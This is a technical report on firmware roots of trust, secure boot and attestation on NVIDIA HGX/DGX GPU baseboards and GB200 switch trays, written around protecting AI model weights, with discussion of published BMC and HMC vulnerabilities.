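# Roots of Trust on GPU Baseboards and Accelerator Modules in AI Servers

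## Firmware on an accelerator board and what a root of trust checks

A root of trust is the component where every security check in a computer system starts, and no other component checks it. In an AI server, it is usually a small security chip on a circuit board or a security processor inside a larger chip. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device before any operating system runs. The root of trust controls which firmware the server's parts may run, and it can produce a signed record of the firmware that did run so that an operator elsewhere can check it. NVIDIA, AMD and Google use roots of trust in servers used to train and run large AI models. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors.

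AI developers care about these components mainly because of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. During training, the weights are in the memory of many accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), and firmware controls each accelerator and most of the parts around it.

### The parts that run firmware

A common type of AI server, such as NVIDIA's DGX H100, holds eight accelerators. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes the DGX H100 as having two trays. The motherboard tray holds the host CPUs, which run the operating system, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that operators use to manage the server remotely. The GPU tray holds the eight GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect them to one another, and the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which manages the GPU tray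 much as the BMC manages the whole server. The GPUs, switches and HMC sit on a circuit board called the baseboard, which NVIDIA also supplies to other server makers under the name HGX.

Many less conspicuous parts also run firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists fifteen firmware entries for the motherboard tray and six for the GPU tray of a newer eight-GPU server. The motherboard entries include the BMC, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the host CPU), several CPLDs (small programmable logic chips), the switches for PCIe (the bus between the CPU and other devices), network adapters, drives, power supplies and a TPM (a standard security chip that holds keys and measurements). The GPU tray entries are the VBIOS, which starts the GPU, and firmware for the NVSwitches, the HMC, the network adapters, an FPGA (a larger programmable logic chip) and the external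 roots of trust, which are security chips that protect the firmware of other parts. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* also lists PCIe switches and retimers (chips that restore the electrical signal on a PCIe link) on the GPU tray.

The lists count kinds of firmware, and a server holds many copies of some kinds. An inventory in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has a separate external root of trust for each GPU, NVSwitch and PCIe switch. The H100 list also includes firmware for PCIe switches from Broadcom, retimers from Astera Labs, network adapters from Intel, power supplies from Delta and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, so an operator who wants to trust the whole server has to trust companies besides NVIDIA.

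Almost none of this firmware is stored on the drive that holds the operating system. The Open Compute Project (OCP), a non-profit that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, describes the general pattern in *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust*. Firmware for the CPU and BMC typically sits on SPI flash, small memory chips that keep their contents without power, and loads from there at start-up. Firmware for extension devices such as network cards sits on the device. The Linux kernel documentation describes the VBIOS of one GPU from NVIDIA's older Ampere generation as a set of images in a ROM, including secure firmware images that hold code for the GPU's internal microcontrollers. The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of part.

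| Part | Job of its firmware | Usual place of storage |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Starts the GPU before the driver loads (VBIOS) | Flash chip beside the GPU |
| NVSwitch | Starts the switch and its links to the GPUs | Flash on the baseboard |
| HMC | Manages and monitors the baseboard | Flash on the baseboard |
| FPGA and CPLDs | Configures logic for power, reset and signals | Flash beside or inside the chip |
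| PCIe switches and retimers | Sets up the links between CPU and devices | Small memory beside the chip |
| Network adapters, drives, power supplies | Runs the device | Memory on the device |
| Host CPU | Starts the CPU and loads the operating system (BIOS) | SPI flash in the motherboard tray |
| BMC | Runs remote management | SPI flash in the motherboard tray |

### Why firmware matters for model weights

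Operators have long encrypted data in storage and on the network, but processors normally work on unencrypted data. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call this gap data in use. It includes weights in accelerator memory during training, unless the operator turns on confidential computing, which prevents the machine's own operator and host software from reading a workload's data. Even then, what is encrypted depends on the hardware. In the eight-GPU mode of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the GPUs encrypt traffic to and from the CPU but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU connection. The later Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic as well.

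Without that protection, firmware on several parts could expose weights. GPU firmware runs on the chip that holds them, and switch firmware controls links over which GPUs exchange them. The BMC is a less obvious route. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a technician logged in to a BMC has full access to the node, including a virtual desktop on the host, power control and firmware updates for peripherals, and that the effects would be catastrophic if that access fell into the wrong hands. In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs close the management paths that could reach a customer's data and leave only basic information about the card's health available.

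Administrators who suspect an intrusion often wipe the drives and reinstall the operating system, but this leaves the flash chips on the boards untouched. Malicious firmware in one of those chips runs again at the next boot, before the new operating system loads. An attacker would try to install it through the same routes that operators use for legitimate updates. On the DGX H100, operators can update firmware over the network, through the BMC and a management interface called Redfish, or from the host operating system.

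A flaw in the BMC software of older DGX servers let the host bypass secure boot protections. According to Vulners' *CVE-2022-42275*, the software accepted commands from the host without authentication and let it write to the host's SPI flash. The flaw affects BMC firmware before version 00.19.07 and has a severity score of 7.7 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and no direct impact on confidentiality. It does not itself leak model weights, but it could give an attacker lasting access from which to look for them.

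### The jobs of a root of trust

A root of trust verifies firmware before it runs. It also measures firmware and settings by computing a cryptographic hash of them (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes), and it reports these measurements with a digital signature. If the installed firmware fails its check, the root of trust helps the device recover by loading a good copy. Terms vary between projects. OpenPRoT's *Terminology*, from an open project for root-of-trust firmware, has separate abbreviations for roots of trust for identity, measurement, update and recovery, although a single chip can fill all of these roles.

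In the Open Compute Project's architecture, a server has one main root of trust for the platform and another for each component. The main one checks the system firmware and the integrity of the peripherals, while each component's root of trust checks its own device and reports to the platform. A component's root of trust may be a separate chip, as on NVIDIA's HGX boards, or part of the accelerator, as in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

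Under the Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), one device cannot attest to the trustworthiness of another. For example, a PCIe bridge may relay messages from an attached drive, but it is not responsible for the drive's trustworthiness. A good report from one GPU is therefore no evidence about the GPU beside it or the switch between them, so an operator has to collect a report from every device that matters.

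Since nothing checks the root of trust, designers try to make its first code impossible to change. They usually put it in mask ROM, which the factory fixes in the silicon. An attacker with physical access can still try to disturb the chip at the moment it checks a signature. *The evolving landscape of secure boot and device attestation* (Gupta, 2025), by an engineer at the memory maker Micron, lists detectors for glitches in voltage, clock frequency and electromagnetic field as defences.

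### Secure boot and measured boot

In the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, secure boot checks the integrity of every piece of code before the device may execute it, for example by verifying that an approved signer signed it. Measured boot collects and reports hashes of every piece of code that loads, and whoever receives the report judges whether the code is acceptable. Only secure boot can stop bad firmware by itself, because with measured boot the code has normally already run when somebody reads the report.

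Secure boot typically begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a hash of its public signing key into fuses, tiny circuits in the chip that can change state only once. At each start the ROM code copies the public key and the first piece of changeable firmware from flash into memory inside the chip. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the firmware. In symbols, with F for the value in the fuses and K for the key that came with the firmware, the device runs the firmware only if

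H(K) = F and Verify(K, signature, H(firmware)) = true.

Firmware that passes then checks the next stage in the same way. If a check fails, the device switches to another copy of the firmware or enters recovery, and OCP requires signature checks on every recovery path too.

If the ROM checked firmware in an external flash chip and then executed it from there, an attacker who controlled the flash could swap the contents in between. Copying the firmware into internal memory prevents this. Where code stays on external flash, OCP's attestation specification requires validation on every read.

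Most designs put a list of keys between the fuses and the firmware. The keys on the list sign the firmware releases, and the private key that matches the fuses signs only the list, so the manufacturer can keep that private key in an offline vault and use it rarely. If someone steals a release key, the manufacturer can revoke it with a new list instead of replacing chips.

An attacker could install an old firmware release with a known hole, because it still carries the manufacturer's valid signature. Anti-rollback prevents this by comparing the firmware's security version number with a minimum stored in fuses. If the minimum is 3, the device rejects correctly signed firmware with security version 2 and accepts version 3 or higher. When the manufacturer fixes a serious flaw, it releases version 4 and raises the minimum to 4. The minimum cannot go down again because fuses change only once. OCP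 makes anti-rollback mandatory and warns that recovery copies need updating, since a backup image below the new minimum will no longer start.

In measured boot, a device often accumulates several measurements in one register. If R is the register's value and d is the hash of the next piece of firmware, the device computes

R_new = H(R_old ‖ d),

where ‖ means joining two strings of bits. Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, software cannot remove an entry or change the order afterwards. OCP requires that a reset clear the register and leave an entry for the reset itself. The layer that is already running must measure the next layer before handing over control, or else that layer could start first and falsify its own entry.

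Secure boot and measurement each cover a weakness in the other. Secure boot accepts any firmware image with a valid signature and a high enough version, so a remote operator cannot tell from a successful start which image ran or whether someone had switched on a debug mode. A measurement shows both. Without secure boot, however, malicious firmware can act until a verifier reads the report and someone responds. OCP's secure boot specification notes that cloud providers cannot rely on attestation alone. Neither mechanism helps much when an attacker exploits a bug in current, properly signed firmware while the device is running. SNIA's *Setting the Security Standard* (2022), a presentation from a storage industry association, lists runtime attacks and bugs in firmware or hardware as outside the threats OCP set out to counter.

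### One attestation, step by step

In attestation, a device sends a signed report of its measurements to a remote party, the verifier, which checks it. Most data-centre devices do this using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry standards body DMTF. One side sends requests and the other responds, and the messages can travel over PCIe or the server's internal management links. According to *Looking Forward*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, SPDM 1.0 defined messages for identity and measurements, and SPDM 1.1 added encrypted sessions. Version 1.3, according to Gupta, lets a device use one key to prove its identity and another to sign measurements.

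The groundwork happens in the factory. The device, or the manufacturer on its behalf, creates a secret that is unique to the device and derives from it an identity key pair. The manufacturer's certificate authority signs a certificate, a statement that this public key belongs to a device of its making. The identity key in turn signs a certificate for an attestation key, which signs the reports. The result is a certificate chain that runs from the report up to the manufacturer's root key:

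manufacturer's root → identity key → attestation key → signed measurements.

In OCP's design, a verification then runs as follows.

1. The verifier asks for the device's certificates and checks each signature up to the manufacturer's root public key, which it must already have from a reliable source.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The device signs a response with its private key. An impostor can copy a genuine device's certificates, since they are public, but it lacks the private key and cannot produce the signature.
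3. The verifier asks for the measurements. The device returns them with a signature that also covers a fresh nonce, which prevents an attacker from replaying a good report recorded last month. In NVIDIA's interface for requesting attestation through the BMC of a data-processing unit (a programmable network card), this number is 32 bytes long, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*.
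4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the vendor publishes as correct for each firmware release.
5. The operator's policy decides the outcome. The server may admit the device, repair it, isolate it or disable it.

In steps 2 and 3, the device computes s = Sign(k, N ‖ M), where N is the nonce, M is the measurements and k is the private attestation key. This formula omits the other protocol messages that the signature covers. The verifier checks s with the public key from the certificate.

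In step 4, the verifier judges the firmware by comparing its hashes with a list of expected values. The OCP specification makes this comparison optional, though it requires the verifier to check certificates and signatures. It also mentions a weaker method, in which the operator accepts a device on first use and afterwards looks for changes from that first measurement. This method catches later tampering but misses anything that was already wrong on delivery.

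Ideally, the server attests each device before the device can do harm. OCP describes a start-up sequence in which the server holds the PCIe bus in reset while it requests attestation from the devices over a side channel, then releases the bus once they pass. If a device later resets or its state changes, the device must signal this and the server must repeat the procedure. Because an attestation only describes a device's state at one moment, OCP recommends that devices be able to answer attestation requests at any time while running.

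Support for SPDM differs between products. OCP's 2023 profile requires SPDM 1.2 or later. NVIDIA's guide to device attestation (2025) specifies SPDM 1.1, with SHA-384 as the hash function and a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature. The cryptography matches OCP's recommendations, but the protocol version is older than the profile requires.

### Four questions for every platform

The NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Caliptra designs differ in many details, but they can be compared by what the platform measures, who signs the firmware, who certifies the device's identity, and who can verify the result.

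OCP asks devices to measure everything that affects their security, including code, security state and configuration, but not settings that change often without affecting security, since those would make every comparison fail. Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, a separate standard for the report's format, requires the nonce, the debug status and the measurements. It recommends that the measurements cover firmware versions, security version numbers, hashes and fuse settings. A server with twenty-one kinds of firmware may produce reports for only a few of them, and OCP lets each operator decide whether to admit a device that cannot attest.

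Whoever holds the firmware signing key can make code that secure boot will accept. On many devices, only the manufacturer holds that key. A thief who obtained it, or a government that compelled its use, could produce malicious firmware with a valid signature. OCP's secure boot specification would let customers replace the manufacturer's keys or add their own. On a device that requires signatures from both the manufacturer and the customer, neither signature may override the other, and the manufacturer may not keep master or backdoor keys.

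A device's certified identity depends on how its secret was created in the factory. If the device generates its own secret, the secret never leaves the chip. Some manufacturers prefer to generate the secret outside the chip and inject it, because this is faster and allows better tests of randomness. The secret then exists for a time in the manufacturer's systems, where a thief could copy it and use it to imitate the device. OCP recommends generating the secret on the device and requires manufacturers to report which method they use. An owner may also issue its own certificate for the device's identity key to show that it has taken possession of that unit.

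To verify a device, an outsider needs the manufacturer's root public key, the reference values and permission to request a report. Without reference values, an outsider can confirm that a genuine device signed some hashes but learns little about the firmware behind them. For its networking products, NVIDIA both vouches for the devices and supplies the reference values, so customers can write their own verifiers, but these still depend on NVIDIA's account of what its firmware should be. Renting a server makes verification harder because the report passes through a machine that somebody else controls. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the operator attest the hardware before creating any virtual machines, and that the customer run a separate attestation from inside the rented virtual machine.

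## NVIDIA HGX boards: security chips beside each component

NVIDIA's HGX H100 and H200 baseboards have an external root of trust (ERoT) beside nearly every component that runs firmware. The public firmware guides for NVIDIA's DGX H100 and H200 servers, which use the same baseboards, list the parts.

### Components with their own chip

NVIDIA's update tool can list every firmware entry on a DGX H100. In NVIDIA's published example, fifteen entries for the GPU tray belong to ERoTs: eight for the GPUs, four for the NVSwitches, and one each for the PCIe switch, the FPGA and the HMC. The HMC is listed as "BMC_0" because it is a kind of baseboard management controller. Two more ERoTs, on the motherboard tray, protect the host's BIOS and BMC.

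That example comes from an H100 server. The evidence for the H200 is indirect. NVIDIA's July 2026 release has a separate VBIOS for each GPU model but a single version of everything else on the GPU tray, including the ERoT firmware, so the two boards probably carry the same set of chips.

The eight PCIe retimers on the tray have no ERoT, although NVIDIA delivers their firmware in the same package as the rest. A retimer might still check its own firmware, but an inventory of versions does not show whether it does.

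NVIDIA has since changed the arrangement. Its inventory for the DGX B300, which uses newer Blackwell-generation GPUs, lists only five ERoTs on the GPU tray and none beside the GPUs.

| Component on the GPU tray | DGX H100: parts | DGX H100: ERoTs | DGX B300: parts | DGX B300: ERoTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| NVSwitch | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| PCIe switch | 1 | 1 | none listed | – |
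| FPGA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HMC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PCIe retimer | 8 | 0 | none listed | – |
| Network adapter for managing NVLink | none listed | – | 1 | 1 |
| ConnectX network adapter | none listed | – | 8 | 0 |
| Total ERoTs | | 15 | | 5 |

Each GPU on both boards also contains its own security processor, which checks the GPU's firmware from inside the chip. On the B300, this processor presumably checks the firmware alone.

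### How the CEC1736 checks firmware

NVIDIA's firmware tables list the chip only as an ERoT. Its part number appears in a Dell support article about updating the H100's security chip, *PowerEdge: XE8640 GPU ERoT Update Failed* (2025). The installer's file name contains "cec1736", the model number of a microcontroller made by Microchip. The installer's version number, 0002.0178, also fits NVIDIA's numbering, since it falls between 02.0150, which NVIDIA (2024) lists for the GPU tray, and 02.0192 in the July 2026 release.

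According to Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield Family* (2022), the chip has a 96 MHz Arm processor core, 384 KB of working memory, a boot ROM that nobody can change and a small block of one-time programmable memory. It can verify RSA signatures with keys of up to 4,096 bits and elliptic-curve signatures with keys of up to 571 bits. Microchip recommends it for processors or GPUs that start from external SPI flash, as the components on an HGX board do.

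The CEC1736 sits between a component and the flash chip that holds the component's firmware. Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield and Secure Boot* describes what happens at power-on. The security chip starts first, holds the component in reset so that it cannot run, and disconnects it from its flash. It then copies the firmware image from the flash into its own internal memory and checks the digital signature. If the signature is valid, the chip releases the component from reset. The security chip's boot ROM also authenticates the chip's own main firmware before that firmware takes over. NVIDIA ships its own builds of the security chip's firmware, so HGX boards may differ in detail from Microchip's description.

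If the signature check fails, the chip can try a backup copy, which Microchip calls the golden image, and the component starts from that copy if its signature is valid. Microchip does not say what happens if both copies fail. Since the chip releases a component only after a successful check, the component would presumably stay in reset, and the operator would find a GPU or switch missing from the server.

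Once the component leaves reset, it reads its firmware from flash itself, so the security chip's check and the component's execution use separate reads of the same flash chip. This is hard to avoid with large images. A management controller such as the HMC typically has tens of megabytes of firmware, but the security chip has only 384 KB of memory, so it has to hash the image in pieces and cannot hand over a verified copy.

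To guard against changes after the check, Microchip's CEC1736 watches the flash while the server runs. It has two monitors for SPI traffic and can also filter messages on the slower management buses. Microchip's announcement, *New Real Time Platform Root of Trust Provides an Entire Chain of Trust*, presents this runtime protection as an advance on NIST SP 800-193, the US government's guidelines for firmware resilience.

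### An update from download to activation

NVIDIA's firmware guides for the DGX H100 document the update procedure but give little detail on what the security chip does. NVIDIA's documentation for its BlueField-3 network cards supplies much of that detail. *Changes and New Features* identifies the CEC1736 as the ERoT for the BMC on BlueField cards, and *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* describes how that chip handles an update. Together with Microchip's description, the two documents give the following sequence.

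1. The operator downloads a single package for the whole GPU tray from NVIDIA's support portal. It holds firmware for the GPUs, NVSwitches, ERoTs, HMC, FPGA, PCIe switch and retimers.
2. The operator stops all work on the GPUs. Even running nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring command, can prevent a VBIOS update, and a heavy load during an update can leave a component unusable.
3. NVIDIA's update tool logs in to the server's BMC, sends the package over the Redfish interface and receives a task number, which the operator uses to follow progress.
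4. The security chip checks the signature on the new image with the same method it uses at power-on and writes the image to flash. On BlueField-3, the BMC and the security chip each keep two copies of their firmware, and an update changes only the inactive copy. If the image fails validation, the task ends with an error that names the component.
5. The operator power-cycles the server. The security chip checks the new image again before it releases the component.
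6. Once the component has started from the new image, the chip copies that image over the old one, so that both copies match. NVIDIA calls this step background copy and enabled it for the DGX H100's ERoTs in a 2023 release of the BMC firmware.

By NVIDIA's estimate the GPU tray takes about eleven minutes to update, before the restart.

The second copy protects against a failed update, so the operator can start again if power fails before the new image becomes active. Until the background copy finishes, the backup is still the old version, including any flaw the update was meant to fix. On the later GB200 and GB300 systems, NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components* lets the operator start the background copy manually and wait until the two versions match, which takes about seven and a half minutes in NVIDIA's sample output.

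On a DGX H100, a normal power cycle activates new firmware on the GPUs and most other parts, but the ERoTs need what NVIDIA calls an AC power cycle. Someone has to unplug and reconnect every power supply, or switch off the power at an external power unit. A normal power cycle probably leaves standby power on, so the ERoT never restarts. In a cluster of several thousand servers, an operator could install an ERoT security fix in an afternoon and still have the old code running weeks later. On BlueField-3 cards with ERoT firmware version 00.02.0180 or later, the operator can instead reset the security chip with a remote command.

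Dell's support article describes a failed ERoT firmware update on a PowerEdge XE8640 server with H100 GPUs. The installer needed direct PCI access to reach the ERoT, but it failed with a Linux kernel message that this access was restricted. The cause was Secure Boot, a host BIOS setting that lets only signed boot software start on the CPU. With Secure Boot on, Linux can enter a lockdown mode that stops even administrators' programs from writing directly to PCI devices, because such a program could alter the running kernel. Dell tells customers to disable Secure Boot, install the update and then enable Secure Boot again.

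The ERoT and the host's Secure Boot do not use each other's keys. The ERoT did not reject the new firmware, and Secure Boot never checked it. Dell's remedy lets the host start unsigned software until someone remembers to turn Secure Boot back on. NVIDIA's other route, through the BMC, does not depend on the host's kernel but requires the BMC password.

### Who signs the firmware

NVIDIA signs the firmware for its accelerator boards and supplies the update packages. The clearest public statement of this is in NVIDIA's documentation for BlueField cards, which describes firmware signed with NVIDIA keys and a hash of the public key in each chip's fuses. The evidence for the HGX board is weaker. The GPU tray package in NVIDIA's *Version 1.0.0*, the first firmware release for the DGX H100, has "prod-signed" in its file name. Dell's article likewise has customers install a file for an NVIDIA component,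 with a version number from NVIDIA's series.

Microchip's CEC1736 lets the company that builds a product choose how the chip authenticates firmware. Microchip sells software for loading keys and settings into the chip and lists "ownership transfer" among the chip's features, so the hardware could in principle accept a new owner's keys. On an HGX board, however, NVIDIA builds the product, and server makers receive it with the security chips already configured.

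NVIDIA's guides describe no way for a server maker or data-centre owner to add its own key. The 2024 guide for the DGX H100 has chapters on updating each component, performing a factory reset and forcing a downgrade to older firmware, but none on signing keys. The chip's identity is similarly restricted, since NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* rules out attestation certificates from anyone but NVIDIA.

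An owner decides when to install firmware updates and can refuse to use a server that reports the wrong firmware. On NVIDIA's older Ampere cards, an owner can also block updates started from the host operating system, so that an intruder on the host cannot start one. But the owner cannot make the hardware require the owner's signature as well as NVIDIA's before the board starts firmware.

The arrangement also benefits customers. Because a server maker cannot sign firmware for the baseboard, an attacker who breaks into the server maker gains no key that the ERoTs accept. On a DGX, NVIDIA also supplies the Platform Key, the top key in the host's separate Secure Boot system. Owners of ordinary servers can usually replace their Platform Key, but doing so changes who may sign the host's boot software and has no effect on the accelerator board.

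### Tampering with the flash bus

Every check an external chip makes depends on the wires between the chip, the flash and the component. In a document on its Titanium security hardware, last updated in September 2024, Google argues that this is a weakness. An attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the SPI bus, which is slow compared with most other links on the board. A root of trust inside the processor is harder to attack, because an extra chip on the board that delivers the wrong firmware cannot get between the processor and its internal check.

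Because the security chip (ERoT) and the component read the firmware separately, an attacker who can attach hardware to the bus could supply genuine firmware to the ERoT during the check and different firmware to the component afterwards. The ERoT would find a valid signature and release the component. The attacker would need physical access and would have to repeat the attack on each board. Google lists insiders with physical access among the threats its hardware must withstand, since technicians and contractors have legitimate reasons to open and repair servers.

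In its announcement of a preconfigured version of its security chip, Microchip says that features such as SPI monitoring can protect firmware from in-person and remote threats, both before and after start-up. Monitoring helps against malicious software that tries to rewrite the flash while the server is running. It is less convincing as protection against added hardware, because a monitor covers only the signals that reach its pins, and an attacker can solder hardware onto the board at a point it doesn't cover. Microchip's product sheet mentions third-party penetration tests but gives no results.

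Google has an interest in the question because it is a founder of Caliptra, the on-die design that its document recommends. Its servers also use a separate security chip, Titan, which sits between the boot flash and the CPU and BMC, so Google is arguing for an internal check as well as an external one.

NVIDIA's H100 GPUs have both an external root-of-trust chip and an on-die root of trust. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, the external chip starts first and authenticates the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the security processor inside the GPU. The FSP's boot ROM then authenticates the same firmware again. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, this ROM is immutable and the FSP must establish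 trust before other GPU firmware may run. An attacker who swapped the firmware on the bus would therefore still need an image with a valid NVIDIA signature. The attacker might be able to substitute an older signed version, in which case only the GPU's rollback protection could stop the attack.

The forum answer covers only the GPU. It is less clear whether the NVSwitches, the FPGA, the PCIe switch and the HMC make a second check inside their own chips. Google's argument applies in full to any that do not. Of these components, the NVSwitches matter most for protecting model weights, because the traffic they carry on the H100 generation is unencrypted.

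The forum answer also explains why NVIDIA adds an external chip to a GPU that can check itself. The ERoT owns the flash chip and controls updates to it, so it makes sense for it to read and authenticate the contents too. The ERoT can also report on itself and the flash over the server's management links without the GPU's help.

When NVIDIA ran short of the CEC1712, an earlier Microchip security chip, it began selling versions of the A100 80GB PCIe card and five other Ampere cards without it. In *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, NVIDIA says the "primary" root of trust inside the GPU should be sufficient for most customers. These cards kept secure boot, secure updates and rollback protection, but lost firmware attestation, revocation of signing keys and updates through the management network.

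On those cards, the external chip mainly added remote control and remote evidence, since the GPU could already refuse bad firmware by itself. The forum answer instead treats the H100's external chip as the more fundamental of the two because it starts first. The two views differ partly in vocabulary. But attestation and key revocation are the functions that help the operator of a training cluster after something has gone wrong, and an operator who bought the cards that were cheaper to supply gave up both.

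### The HGX Management Controller

The HMC reports the firmware versions of the GPU tray's parts over Redfish, and the server's own BMC includes them in its inventory. The HMC is part of NVIDIA's baseboard, so a Dell server has a Dell BMC and an HMC running NVIDIA firmware. Administrator rights on the BMC should not automatically give administrator rights on the HMC.

In March 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that broke this separation. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-0114*, which repeats NVIDIA's wording, someone with administrative access to the BMC of a Hopper HGX eight-GPU system may be able to reach the HMC as an administrator. This could allow code execution, denial of service, privilege escalation, information disclosure and data tampering. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, and Exploit Intel lists no known exploitation. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025),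 gives 5 March 2025 as the publication date and names NVIDIA as the organisation that assigned the CVE number.

Version 1.6.0 of the HGX firmware fixes the flaw, according to a UAE Cyber Security Council advisory that summarises NVIDIA's bulletin. By July 2026, NVIDIA's package for the DGX H100 and H200 had reached version 1.9.0, so a server with current firmware no longer has the flaw.

BMC access is common in a data centre. NVIDIA's update tool needs a BMC user name and password for every server, and an operator updating many servers at once can put all their addresses and credentials in one file. Anyone who copied that file could have gained control of the HMC on every listed server with an unpatched board. NVIDIA does not say what information an intruder could read from the HMC. The score is low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability, which suggests that NVIDIA was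 more concerned about sabotage than theft. An intruder could still attack the GPUs from the HMC.

The same bulletin covers a flaw in the GPU's VBIOS. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-0141*, a customer with access to a rented GPU may be able to write to an unsupported register and put the GPU in a bad state. The flaw's score is 6.8, and the only listed effect is denial of service. Affected versions include HMC build HGX-22.10-1-rc57, the build in NVIDIA's April 2024 guide for the DGX H100. The flaw does not expose weights, but a customer could use it to disable the cloud provider's hardware, which other customers need.

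NVIDIA's later boards had a flaw with the same effect as the first one. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) relays a notice of 16 September 2025 about the HMC and BMC in DGX and HGX systems. According to the description reproduced in *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a BMC administrator could again gain administrator access to the HMC, this time on the GB200, GB300 and B300. An entry on a vulnerability tracking site, *CVE-2025-23337*, lists version 1.3 as the fixed firmware for the GB200. It is unclear from the descriptions whether the two flaws have a common cause, but NVIDIA has had to repair the boundary between BMC and HMC on two generations of hardware.

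CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), from Croatia's national response team, gives the 2025 flaw a score of 6.7, which makes it look milder than the 2024 flaw, scored 8.1. Most of the gap arises because the scoring system raises the result if an attack on one component affects others, and NVIDIA's score includes that increase for the 2024 flaw but not for the 2025 flaw. Without the increase, the 2024 flaw would score 6.3, below the 2025 flaw's 6.7, because the 2025 assessment rates the effect on confidentiality as high instead of low. For an operator mainly concerned about the theft of weights, the 2025 flaw is more worrying on paper. The tracking site's own score of 8.7 does not match the ratings it lists, which also work out to 6.7.

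NVIDIA has also reported a flaw in another controller on the B300. Vulners' *CVE-2025-33242* describes a problem in the ConnectX-8 network adapters' controller that could let an attacker change unsupported registers, causing denial of service and data tampering. The ConnectX adapters on that board have no ERoT of their own.

### Why a signature check does not stop these flaws

Every HGX H100 board has an ERoT beside the HMC, and CVE-2024-0114 existed anyway. The ERoT checks that NVIDIA signed the HMC's firmware and that nobody has changed it since. The vulnerable firmware passed both tests, because NVIDIA had written the mistake into the firmware and then signed it. If F is the vulnerable image, σ its signature and K the public key, then

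Verify(K, σ, H(F)) = true

on the day of the release and on the day after the bulletin. The signature depends only on the bytes of the image and the key, and neither of them changes when somebody discovers a flaw.

Attestation has a similar limitation. The measurement of a vulnerable HMC release matches its reference value until NVIDIA or the operator marks that release as unacceptable, and an intruder who misuses the running program does not change the measurement.

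The ERoT makes it harder for an intruder to keep access after a restart. If the intruder replaced the HMC's image in flash with a modified one, the signature check would fail at the next start and the ERoT would turn to the backup copy. Data that changes in normal use is harder to protect, because a signature made in advance cannot cover it. NVIDIA's list of possible errors for a BlueField BMC includes a file system that is still mounted as writable when the ERoT tries to reset, so the BlueField BMC evidently keeps some data outside the fixed image. If the HMC does the same, an intruder might leave altered settings there that survive a restart.

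The old image also keeps its valid signature after the fix, so only rollback protection or revocation can stop someone with the right access from reinstalling it. Microchip's chip lets the key owner revoke an image that was once valid, and NVIDIA named key revocation as a benefit of the external chip on its Ampere cards. NVIDIA does not say whether it has used rollback protection or revocation against the HMC versions with the 2024 flaw.

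NVIDIA's guidance on downgrades is mixed. The 2024 guide for the DGX H100 has a chapter on forcing a downgrade, which is useful when a new release causes faults. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* is stricter for customers who use the confidential computing features of HGX Hopper systems. Once they install firmware 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier, a range that includes every version from before the 1.6.0 fix. "Not supported" may mean that the hardware refuses the old firmware, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who installs it. The rule does not cover operators who do not use those features.

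An operator can read the HMC's firmware version from the server's firmware inventory, but that list is unsigned and passes through the BMC, so an intruder who controlled the BMC could change the version number. To confirm which firmware the HMC started from, the operator needs the ERoT's signed measurements.

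## NVIDIA GB200 switch trays: what the security chips report

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL fills a rack with compute trays, which hold the CPUs, GPUs and network adapters, and switch trays, which hold the NVSwitch chips that pass data between GPUs over NVLink. That data can include model weights during training, so an operator who wants to protect the weights has reason to check the switch trays as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA's device attestation documentation describes what each security chip on a switch tray reports. Its *Document Revision History* dates version 5.0 to March 2026 and lists version 6.0 without a date.

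### The parts that attest

A switch tray has two NVSwitch chips, a BMC, an FPGA and a host CPU on a plug-in module called COMex. The CPU runs NVOS, which NVIDIA describes as a Linux-based operating system for these trays. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists an ERoT for the BMC, the FPGA, the host CPU's firmware and each NVSwitch, plus a separate TPM.

| Attesting part | What it attests | Form of the report |
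|---|---|---|
| BMC's ERoT | The BMC's firmware image | SPDM 1.1 |
| FPGA's ERoT | The file that configures the FPGA's logic | SPDM 1.1 |
| Host CPU's ERoT | The CPU's UEFI firmware (the modern form of BIOS) | SPDM 1.1 |
| ERoT of each NVSwitch | The switch's firmware image | SPDM 1.1 |
| Host CPU's TPM | NVOS boot loaders and UEFI settings | Signed TPM quote |

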